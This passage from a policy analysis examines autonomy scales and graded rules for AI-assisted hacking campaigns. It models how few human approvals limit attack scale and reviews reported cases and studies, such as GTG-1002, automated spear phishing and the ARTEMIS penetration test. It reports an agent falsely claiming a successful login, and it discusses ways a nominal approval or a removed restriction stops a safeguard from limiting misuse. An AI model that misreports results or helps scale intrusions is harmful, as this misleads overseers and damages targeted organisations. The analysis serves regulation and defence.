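Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment to SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation.

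Four more recent scales are useful here, although they were made for other purposes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role its user plays. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the driving levels to the hacking tools that security testers use, partly to stop vendors from selling automated tools as autonomous ones. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) contains a scale for tasks in AI research, which Anthropic used for its index. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from MR1 to MR5 based on its intended use, capabilities and level of autonomy.

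| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mayoral-Vilches: hacking tools | Epoch AI: research tasks | NVIDIA: autonomy criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | No tools at all | AI adds nothing | (none) |
| 1 | Operator: directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Tools carry out a person's commands | Marginal: occasionally convenient | A model that people query directly |
| 2 | Collaborator: user and agent plan and work together | AI suggests plans, and a person carries them out | Assists: speeds up parts of the task | Deterministic agent |
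| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | AI completes attack sequences in defined scenarios, and a person handles exceptions | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off | AI handles the whole security assessment with minimal intervention | Leads: does most of the task, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
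| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | AI handles every task in all conditions | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | Autonomous agent without user approval |

The labels are easy to confuse. The "operator" in Feng's scale directs everything, whereas the operator of a supervised campaign does far less. The AI is the "consultant" at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but the user is the consultant at level 3 of Feng's scale.

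The scales also set different requirements for their top levels. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That judgement is plausible on Mayoral-Vilches's scale, where Level 5 means handling all cybersecurity tasks in all conditions. Epoch AI instead rates individual tasks, so Astra's unaided break-ins on the Zero Energy test network would probably count as level 5 for that task.

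### Where the example campaign falls

The invented campaign's level on Feng's scale depends on what the operator does in the five ten-minute reviews of each target. The campaign is at L4 if the operator only approves the next stage, and closer to L3 if the operator supplies expertise or changes the direction of the work.

Feng and colleagues also count an AI as a user when it issues the request. If one agent directs the others and approves their work, the agents under it could be at L4 with no person involved. A law that used this scale would have to specify that the approver is human.

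Mayoral-Vilches's scale could place the campaign at Level 3 or Level 4. He separates the two levels partly by whether the system can fix the flaws it finds as well as exploit them. A criminal has no use for fixing flaws, which suggests Level 3, and he writes that any system requiring human clicks is at Level 3 "at most". But he also describes Level 4 systems as needing minimal intervention and still requiring oversight, which fits the campaign equally well. He rules out Level 5 for any system whose decisions a person can veto.

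Epoch AI's level 4 is the closest match, because its supervisor both approves and corrects the work. An operator who redirects the agents therefore stays at level 4 unless the direction becomes close and constant. The campaign might instead reach level 5, which allows "little" human involvement, since the operator's share of the time is only about 5 per cent. Mint describes Anthropic's AL5 as having no human in the loop, which would keep the campaign at AL4.

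The campaign scores MR4 on NVIDIA's autonomy criterion. But a model's overall score is its highest score on any of the three criteria, and a general-purpose frontier model scores MR5 for its wide range of undefined capabilities, so autonomy would change the result only for a narrower model.

All four scales can place the campaign below their top level, usually by one step and sometimes by two. The scales differ on whether redirecting the agents lowers the level, so a law that referred to "level 4 autonomy" without naming a scale would be unclear to developers.

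### Safeguards for each level

AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, concluded from a meeting on risk tiers that each tier should have corresponding mitigations. NVIDIA's scheme is one example. For an MR3 model, engineers document and periodically review their risk mitigations. An MR4 model also needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. At MR5, an independent committee must approve the assessment.

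A graded rule for hacking could use Feng's levels as in the illustration below, which doesn't come from any framework. The rule covers one task, breaking into reasonably hardened organisations, and grades a model by the highest level at which it can do that task reliably.

| Level the model can support | Protection against misuse | Protection during development |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 | Usage rules and routine monitoring | Ordinary security |
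| L3 | Refusals, filters for hacking, and monitoring across accounts | Stronger security for the model's weights |
| L4 | The same, plus identity checks for advanced functions and no public release of the weights | The same as L3 |
| L5 | The same as L4 | The same, plus isolation and monitoring of every action the model takes |

Protection against misuse reaches full strength at L4 because of an argument by Feng and colleagues, who criticise company frameworks for testing whether a model can complete a task alone, such as earning its own revenue. An L4 agent might fail a test that an L5 agent passes, but the two carry similar risks if a user can make the L4 agent succeed "with a simple approval", which a criminal would give. The step from L4 to L5 matters more when the model itself is misaligned, so the extra protection at L5 applies during development.

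For a supervised campaign, the main change is that a developer no longer gains much by showing that its model needs a person. At OpenAI, showing this can rule out the Critical level. Under the illustrative rule, the model behind the invented campaign would be at L4 if the agents needed the five approvals and at L5 if they didn't. The operator would face the same refusals and identity checks at both levels.

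A drawback of grading is that more levels create more boundaries to argue about. Epoch AI's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective". A mistake of one level does less damage when neighbouring levels have similar protections, but in the table the large increases in protection come at L3 and L4. Developers would have most reason to dispute those two boundaries, and the difference between consulting a person (L3) and asking for approval (L4) is not sharp. In Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that writes a report, the agent may ask the user at L3 to describe the format they want, while at L4 it chooses a format and asks for confirmation.

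### The level a misuser chooses

The main difficulty for a graded rule is that most autonomy scales describe how people deploy a system, and in a criminal campaign the criminal decides how to deploy it.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can set it independently of capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They propose "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body, such as a government institute, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

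Certificates suit a company that sells a finished agent to honest customers. They offer little protection against someone who builds their own agent around a model, or downloads the model and removes its restrictions. Even if a product pauses for approval, its user may be able to write a short program that approves everything.

Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary use, describing autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the design of the software that tests before release can't fully capture. But a developer choosing safeguards before release can consider the supportable level, the highest level at which a model could do a given task reliably with good tools. Anyone can run a model below its supportable level, but a misuser who runs it above that level will mostly fail. The supportable level therefore limits what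 misusers can do, whereas a deployment level records one user's choice. Feng and colleagues sketch a test for the supportable level, in which a person gives an agent no help at first and then gradually more until it succeeds.

The autonomy a model is given in deployment can be a poor guide to the level it can support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, which suggested to Anthropic that its existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Changes in who used the product, and for what, may also have affected the figures. But a developer that classified its models by typical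 use would probably have rated them too low.

The level of autonomy a model can support may also rise after release, when somebody builds better tools around it. The developer would then have to repeat its assessment, much as the proposed certificates would need renewing.

Deployment levels remain useful for incident reports, which are concerned with how a campaign actually ran. A law like SB 53 could require developers to report every sufficiently damaging attack and estimate its level, instead of excluding attacks with meaningful human involvement. The state would then learn about supervised campaigns, and disputes over the operator's role would affect only the estimated level, not whether the attack is reported. The estimates would be crude. Anthropic, for example, had no reliable way to link separate requests to its public interface into a single session. Its automated classifier also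 sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so its estimate that 73 per cent of agents' actions had a human in the loop is an upper bound.

### Autonomy and harm

Autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. An L4 system isn't twice as autonomous as an L2 system, and it may not be more dangerous. Anthropic had Claude score almost a million agent actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

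A graded rule can deal with this by assigning levels to a task that is already dangerous, as the illustrative table does. It would also have to avoid averaging the levels, as Anthropic's index does by reporting how much work is at or above a given level.

Differences within a level are harder to handle. Suppose two operators only approve what their agents propose, but one spends 50 minutes on each target and the other spends 50 seconds. Both campaigns are at L4, although the second operator could cover 60 times as many targets in the same time. A developer that used autonomy levels would still need a measure of labour to tell these campaigns apart.

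### Campaigns that mix levels

In GTG-1002, the people who chose the targets were acting as operators, which is L1 on Feng's scale, but parts of the reconnaissance may have run at L4 or L5. If a campaign's level is the highest level in any phase, almost every modern campaign is at L5, because hackers have long used software that scans for weaknesses unattended. If it is the lowest, any campaign in which a person picks the victims is at L1.

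Anthropic's index avoids the problem by rating tasks separately. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Anthropic's models were judging their own contribution. The resulting spread of levels is informative, but a developer can't tell from it which safeguards to apply.

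Another option is to grade a campaign by the longest time it runs unattended. The invented campaign would score three hours, regardless of how long the operator had spent choosing targets beforehand. This measure is a number rather than a category, and a developer can estimate it from the gaps between a user's instructions.

Elapsed time has its own problems, some of which Anthropic points out. Faster models finish sooner, and agents working in parallel do the same work in a shorter stretch. Twenty agents running at once for nine minutes do as much as one agent in three hours. An operator could also cut the stretch in half by clicking a button halfway through.

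A better version would measure the work agents complete between human decisions that change what they do, in the hours a skilled person would need for it. If an operator approved everything without reading it, all the agents' work on a target would count as one uninterrupted stretch. As with the labour clause, reviewers would have to estimate how long the work would take people.

### Token approvals

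Companies gain less from adding a nominal approver, as some might to escape older rules on automation, when the rule is graded. In NVIDIA's scheme, adding human oversight to an otherwise autonomous agent lowers its autonomy score by one step, so the head of a business unit may be able to approve it instead of an independent committee. The agent then gets less scrutiny but stays within the scheme. If a developer grades the level of autonomy a model can support, an approval step added by a user doesn't change the grade, because the model could still work without it.

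It can be hard to tell whether an approval was necessary. XBOW, an AI hacking tool that its maker advertised as needing "no human input", topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site that pays people for reporting flaws. The company's security team reviewed its reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches takes this review as evidence that XBOW was not autonomous. For assessing risk, it would be more useful to know how many of the 1,060 reports the reviewers corrected or rejected, because a criminal doesn't have to follow HackerOne's policy and can tolerate many more mistakes.

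### Legitimate users at the same level

Much legitimate work now happens one step below full autonomy. Anthropic does about a quarter of its AI research at that level, with about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

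Anthropic argues from this that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because experienced users supervise by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its data support the narrower point that fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. A graded rule that penalised anyone working at L4 would burden these users, while criminals would ignore it.

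Grading a model's ability to do one dangerous task avoids most of this burden. A software company whose agents write code at L4 would face no new restrictions on that work, but security testers would face them because they do the same task as criminals, often at the same level. Autonomy scales don't measure whether a target has agreed to an attack, so a developer has to find this out separately, for example by checking who its customers are and what they have permission to test.

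## How far a few human approvals limit the scale of a campaign

The number of targets an operator can reach depends on how much of the operator's time each target takes, which an autonomy level doesn't show. In the invented campaign, with five ten-minute approvals per target, one person could in theory attack up to 48 organisations in a 40-hour working week. The best-documented campaign by a single person ran at about a fifth of that rate.

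### The human share of the work

Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours and agents take over 90 of them. The person can then finish ten such jobs in the time that one used to take. If people still do a share *h* of the work, one person's output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*h*. Amdahl's law sets the same limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

An operator can do the work of at most 5 people when the human share is 20 per cent, 10 people at 10 per cent and 100 people at 1 per cent. At zero there is no limit. Cutting the share from 20 to 10 per cent adds the output of five people, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent adds the output of fifty, so measurement errors matter most when the share is small. A reviewer who can't tell 1 per cent from 2 doesn't know whether an operator can do the work of 100 people or of 50.

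### Agents that run in parallel

The limit can also be calculated from the operator's timetable. If agents can work on a target unattended for a time *N* and then need a person's attention for a time *I*, one person can keep work going on (*N* + *I*)/*I* targets by attending to each while the agents work on the others.

In the invented campaign, with times in minutes, one operator can therefore run (180 + 10)/10 = 19 streams. At 50 minutes per target, the operator can handle 48 targets in a 40-hour week. The table shows the effect of fewer approvals, if each still takes ten minutes and the agents still work 15 hours on each target. The last column gives the time needed to attack 500 targets, enough to reach SB 53's $1 billion at $2 million each.

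| Approvals per target | Operator's time per target | Streams one operator can run | Targets per 40-hour week | Weeks to attack 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | 19 | 48 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 31 | 80 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 91 | 240 | 2.1 |
| 0 | None | No limit | No limit | Depends on computing |

Requiring five approvals per target would hardly hold back an operator trying to do $1 billion in damage, but it would be a much stronger limit on severe harm as OpenAI defines it. At $2 million in damage per target, causing severe harm would take 100,000 targets, which would occupy one operator for 40 years or 40 operators for one year. If each attack did $200 million in damage, one operator would need only 21 weeks.

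The two formulas give the same answer when the human share is measured in time. Fifty minutes out of 950 is about 5.3 per cent, and 1/0.053 is about 19. The answers differ when agents work faster or slower than people, so the number of streams is a poor guide to the labour saved. If a person could do in 30 minutes what the agents do in three hours, the agents would cut the human work from 40 minutes to 10. The operator could still run 19 streams, but output would rise only fourfold. If the same agent work would take a person 30 hours, output would rise 181-fold.

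### What people manage when they supervise robots

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person controls "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the stream formula for robots, calling *N* the neglect time and *I* the interaction effort. They pointed out that a slower robot can go longer without attention because it takes longer to get into trouble, so fan-out rises even though the robot achieves no more.

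The formula holds only with perfect scheduling, meaning the operator is never idle and no two streams need attention at once. It also leaves out rework. Olsen and Goodrich expected attention per robot to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. They also described task saturation, in which extra robots stop helping because there is too little left to do or they get in each other's way. A campaign that runs out of worthwhile targets would be saturated in the same sense.

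*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze. Each person had 18 robots. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, people kept an average of 9.1 active in the easier mazes and 5.1 in the harder ones. When the robots stopped at every obstacle, people kept fewer than two active.

Olsen and Wood first measured how long each type of robot could run alone, then found that the robots ran alone for less time in practice. People redirected robots before they got stuck, and often gave them shorter tasks than the robots could have handled because they didn't trust them. Similarly, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports that the two most common models overestimate how many robots one person can manage, and that the gap grows as people misjudge what the robots can do.

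Waiting accounts for much of the error. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. The number of drones one person was predicted to control fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. The same cuts would reduce the 19 streams in the invented campaign to about 6 and 12 respectively.

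Hacking agents probably lose less from waiting than drones do. A drone may crash without instructions, but agents can usually pause overnight. A long pause does give defenders more time to notice them. An operator can therefore start more than 19 streams and keep a queue of work ready for review. The agents lose time in the queue, but the operator still gets through nearly as many targets.

Extra attention reduces the number of targets more. If the operator needs another five minutes to recall each target before a review, the weekly total falls from 48 targets to 32. If one stage on every target also has to run again, it falls to about 27. A threshold based on the ideal figure would therefore overstate the danger, but probably only by a factor of two or three.

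### The step from one approval to none

If a human must approve each target even once, doubling the size of a campaign takes twice as much of the operator's time or a second operator. Each new operator wants payment, may make mistakes and can talk to the police. Without approvals, the campaign grows with the number of agents. People who favour a full-autonomy threshold can argue that this makes fully autonomous campaigns different in kind.

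Their opponents can point to the rest of the table, where going from five approvals to one multiplies the weekly total by five while the agents still depend on a person. An operator could also approve targets in batches. If each ten-minute review covered 100 targets, one person could approve 24,000 targets a week. The campaign would still need some human involvement, but this would no longer limit its scale.

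Computing capacity also limits a campaign, possibly before the operator's time does. In the hypothetical campaign, 240 targets a week take 3,600 hours of agent work, or about 21 agents running day and night. An operator with only that many agents would not reach more targets by removing the last approval. Without that approval, 64 agents could handle about 720 targets a week, three times as many, and a tenfold increase would take about 214 agents.

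It is uncertain whether attackers can get that much computing, but some don't pay for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous nine months, describes several groups that ran their attacks using AI access keys they had stolen from other organisations. Those organisations paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names.

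### How GTG-1002 divided the work

GTG-1002 is the best-known example of a supervised campaign, and Anthropic is almost the only source of information about it. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

People did most of the work at the start, when they chose the targets and built software that directed several instances of Claude. The software relied mainly on publicly available security tools, and the attackers focused their own development on connecting them.

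Claude then examined several targets at once and kept separate records for each. These records let it resume work on a target days later without a person reconstructing what had happened, and they helped one operator take over from another. People returned mainly to approve the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the removal of data.

Anthropic's two timed sample sequences make it possible to apply the stream formula.

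| Sequence | Claude's work | Operator's work | Streams per operator, full range | Streams per operator, if longer runs need longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 7–121 | 25–31 |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 7–73 | 19–25 |

The ends of the full range come from pairing the shortest agent run with the longest review, and the longest run with the shortest review. Both pairings are possible but unlikely to be typical. If longer runs go with longer reviews, one operator could attend to roughly 20 to 30 streams. These figures show only what the operators' time would have allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many operators took part or how many targets each one handled.

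Anthropic's overall estimate, a human share of 10 to 20 per cent, implies a much lower limit of 5 to 10 times one person's output. One reason is that this share covers the whole campaign, including the early stage, when people did most of the work, whereas the sample sequences come from the middle, when the agents did most of it. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about robots that run alone for long periods but first need a lot of engineering, which is also a form of human attention.

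Anthropic also inferred the division of labour from the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns of use, rather than timing the work. It sees only what passes through Claude, so it would miss an operator who spent half an hour testing a stolen password by hand. Fairly little hidden work would reconcile the two estimates. At the midpoints of the first sequence's ranges, Claude works for 150 minutes and the operator for 6, a human share of just under 4 per cent. That share would reach 10 per cent with another 11 minutes of hidden work by the operator, and 20 per cent with another 32.

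### The "4–6 decision points"

Accounts of GTG-1002 often mention four to six human decisions. The figure comes from Anthropic's shorter announcement of 13 November 2025, which describes "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", and doesn't appear in the full report. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the number, and "perhaps" suggests an estimate rather than a count.

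How many targets each human decision covered depends heavily on what "campaign" means. Anthropic seems to use the word for an attack on a single organisation. In the full report, it writes that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", and it describes Claude keeping separate records for each active campaign. On this reading, choosing the target and passing the three gates makes four decisions, which fits the lower end of the estimate. If Anthropic instead meant the whole operation, people made about one decision for every five to eight targets.

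On that reading, the five approvals in the invented campaign are close to the real pattern. If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, as in the sample sequences, people spent between 8 minutes and 2 hours on each target. Decisions on all 30 targets would have taken 4 to 60 hours, and probably less, because most attacks failed and may never have reached the later approvals. A group that Anthropic describes as well resourced could easily have found the time, so the approvals probably did not limit GTG-1002 to 30 targets.

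### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it was published. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that models that refuse or mislead other users would work so obediently for attackers. SC Media's commentary *Anthropic's AI disclosure* was more receptive, but introduced its conclusions with "if accurate".

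Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed the division of labour. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and its November report contains no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and used the report to recommend that security teams adopt such tools, although it has some reason not to exaggerate how much its product helped spies.

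Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak, then within a day corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction matters because Anthropic relied on the pace of activity to show that the AI was working alone. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, but the rate is not evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the results.

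The percentages are more in doubt than the existence of the campaign. If people did 40 per cent of the work instead of 10 to 20, AI could multiply each person's output by at most 2.5 instead of 5 to 10, and GTG-1002 would be a weak example of a small human share having a large effect. The campaigns that companies have described since then matter partly because they don't depend on that estimate.

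### Operators and targets in later campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the most detail on how many people ran each operation. Anthropic also published technical traces for some cases, and Microsoft had already described a method that one of the groups used. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so these cases are better evidence of what operators can do than of what they usually do.

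AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Amazon's investigators could see the operation in unusual detail because the attackers had left their plans and victims' data on an unprotected server.

| Case | People | Targets | Time | Result |
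|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029, political hacking | One | 42 organisations | About a month | Access to at least 14 |
| GTG-50020, extortion | Not stated | About 30 AI companies | About four days | Never reached its stated goal, an unreleased Claude model |
| GTG-10007, espionage | Several | About 50 organisations | Not stated | Access to at least three |
| GTG-20006, espionage | Several | More than 20 organisations | Not stated | Email records from at least eight |
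| Firewalls | One person or a small group | More than 600 devices | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Deeper access to several organisations |

GTG-50029 gives the clearest comparison between a real campaign and the approval limit. One French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and got into a third of them. At five approvals per target, the stream formula would allow about 190 targets in four weeks, roughly five times as many as this operator tracked. The formula also leaves out the tools and the searchable database of stolen personal records that the operator built during the campaign. Approvals are unlikely to be what holds operators back when they stay this far below the limit.

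GTG-50020 moved faster. The attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against about 30 companies with small changes. If one person did this in four eight-hour days, they spent an average of at most 64 minutes on each company, close to the 50 minutes in the invented campaign. Repetition explains some of the speed, since an operator who has already solved a problem needs less time to review the next attempt.

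The firewall campaign reached many more targets because the attackers looked for devices with weak passwords and no second login check, and moved on when they met a well-defended network. They used AI mainly to write tools and plans, and couldn't adapt when a plan failed. Some of the 600 devices belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims, but AWS judged that an operation of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

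An operator who abandons every difficult target keeps the average review short, so human attention limits campaigns against weak targets much less than campaigns against hardened ones. OpenAI lists attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets as an example of what its High threshold covers, so the threshold could miss the campaigns that are easiest to scale.

Counting approvals per target can also understate the damage when one target holds other organisations' data. In one case that Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, an attacker broke into a software provider and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If five ten-minute approvals had covered the whole operation, it would have required 15 seconds of human time per affected customer.

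Anthropic summarises its cases as "dozens of victims handled in parallel by individual operators". It found that people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. A limit on the number of targets does little to prevent a severe attack on a single important one.

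Skill in orchestrating agents may matter more than skill in hacking. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical ability, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Good orchestration largely serves to reduce how often agents need a person.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Supervision is easier to study in lawful work, because the person in charge can describe it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner converted Bun, a widely used set of tools he created for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to convert it. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the result, because Anthropic owns Bun and he used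 an unreleased Anthropic model.

One engineer had 64 agents working in parallel during one stage, when four groups of 16 converted files at the same time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts that stage at about two days, followed by about 12 hours of fixing errors that stopped the new code from compiling. Sumner doesn't claim that he ran 50 workflows at once.

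Sumner did much more than give a few approvals. He spent about three hours working out the conversion rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. If a small team means three people working 230 days each, the project took about one-sixtieth of the team's time, not counting the monitoring he did after the 11 days. So a project can save a lot of labour even if it keeps one person busy almost the whole time.

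Sumner's use of that time doesn't fit the stream formula well. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing each other's work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions that all the agents followed, and the work resumed without him repairing the files one by one. The formula counts attention to each stream separately, but one correction to shared instructions improves every stream.

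GTG-20006 worked similarly in part of its operation. In its automated phishing, the human operator stepped in mostly to refine the instructions that drove the workflows. The time this takes does not depend on the number of targets. For example, twenty hours spent improving instructions comes to an hour per target over 20 targets, but only 36 seconds per target over 2,000. Even if the operator intervened often and meaningfully, the human share of the work would shrink as the campaign grew.

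Bun also had a test suite with about a million automatic checks, and other agents reviewed every change, so Sumner didn't have to judge each piece of code himself. Hackers have some equivalent, because software can test whether a stolen password works. GTG-50020's agents retested their findings for working access before adding them to a report. An operator can drop an approval without losing much where software can check the result this easily, but no such test can determine which stolen documents are worth keeping.

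## What the human adds, and how human-AI teams compare with agents alone

A full-autonomy threshold marks a meaningful step only if the human at a checkpoint supplies skill that the agents lack, rather than just approving their work.

To find out whether a person improves an AI agent's work, researchers have to compare agents alone with the same agents plus a person, but few studies do. Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and hacking contests mostly compare AI with people, so good AI results in either don't show whether a person would help.

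Research outside hacking gives some reason to doubt that a person usually helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and approving an agent's next step is also a decision. But the experiments predate agents that could carry out long hacking operations.

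### Phishing emails with and without a human editor

An early phishing experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested AI both with and without human correction, a comparison that most studies lack. It randomly assigned 101 people recruited around universities to four groups. Among those sent ordinary phishing emails, 12 per cent clicked a link. The rate was 54 per cent for emails by human experts and also for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone. When a person could correct the AI's work before it went out, 56 per cent clicked.

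Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click changed a group's result by about 4 percentage points. The 2-point gain from human editing was smaller than that, and the experiment was too small to rule out a larger benefit.

The human editors corrected the AI's research on 8 per cent of recipients, usually because it might have found the wrong person. They changed the text of 48 per cent of the emails, but three-quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word, and the researchers thought some were unnecessary. The researchers judged that 75 per cent of AI-written emails from 2023 had needed changes to be credible or relevant, and that none of the 2024 emails did. The 2023 sample may have been very small, since every percentage for that year is a multiple of 25.

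Checking and correcting each AI-written email took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds, compared with about 34 minutes to do the same research and writing by hand. One person could therefore send roughly 70 emails in a 40-hour week by hand and 890 with the AI. Without the check, only the computing cost, about four cents per email, would limit the number. The person added almost nothing to the quality of the emails but limited how many could go out, so an operator who cared about volume would stop checking.

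The experiment covers only one early stage of a malicious campaign. It measured clicks rather than break-ins, and the recipients had agreed to receive emails, which they thought would be marketing. The models are also two years old, though newer ones are unlikely to need more editing.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

Penetration testers break into organisations with permission, which is the closest lawful equivalent to an intrusion. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten of them to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and ran AI agents on the same network. In the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, one agent directs others and a component checks their reports. The human testers and ARTEMIS each had about ten hours.

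The table shows some of the results. A flaw earned more points if it was serious or hard to find and exploit. The formula does not deduct points for false reports.

| Participant | Flaws reported | Share that were real | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
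| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler hacking agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The best version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and nobody directed its work. A researcher watched throughout, but only to stop it if it did something unsafe.

GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, so part of the agents' success came from the people who wrote the software around the model. This human contribution comes before the campaign and doesn't appear at any checkpoint. The time it takes can vary widely. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a contest in which one AI team spent about 500 hours building its system and another spent 17 hours refining prompts for existing ones. Four of the six AI teams solved nearly every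 challenge. People can use such software without the skill needed to build it, and Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS.

The agents' false reports suggest that a person could play a modest role by checking the agents' work. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports, whereas two of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS, the best agent system, were wrong. In one, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in to a system that had only sent it back to the login page. Anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. A person who catches such mistakes does more than sign off on the reports, but doesn't need rare skills.

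Lin and colleagues also tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of five strengths. It found three of the flaws with the strongest hint, but only one when the hint just named the machine. It found each flaw with at least one of the hints. The researchers concluded that the agents had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* also reports that agents were generally highly proficient at directed tasks, which it contrasts with a more realistic, less directed approach.

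This resembles the worrying case where a few minutes of an operator's time make a large difference, but the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers. An operator facing an unfamiliar network would have to spot the flaw before hinting at it, which takes the skill that the agents lack and probably more than a few minutes. ARTEMIS also had only one attempt with each hint, and the results were erratic. It found one flaw when told only which machine to examine, but missed the same flaw when given the strongest hint.

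The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The experiment therefore can't show whether a person helps agents evade defenders who fight back. In December 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, whose team's agent won several hacking contests that year, argued that contests in which teams also defend their own systems test adaptive reasoning that remained "uniquely human, for now".

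### Hints and chat assistants in a hacking contest

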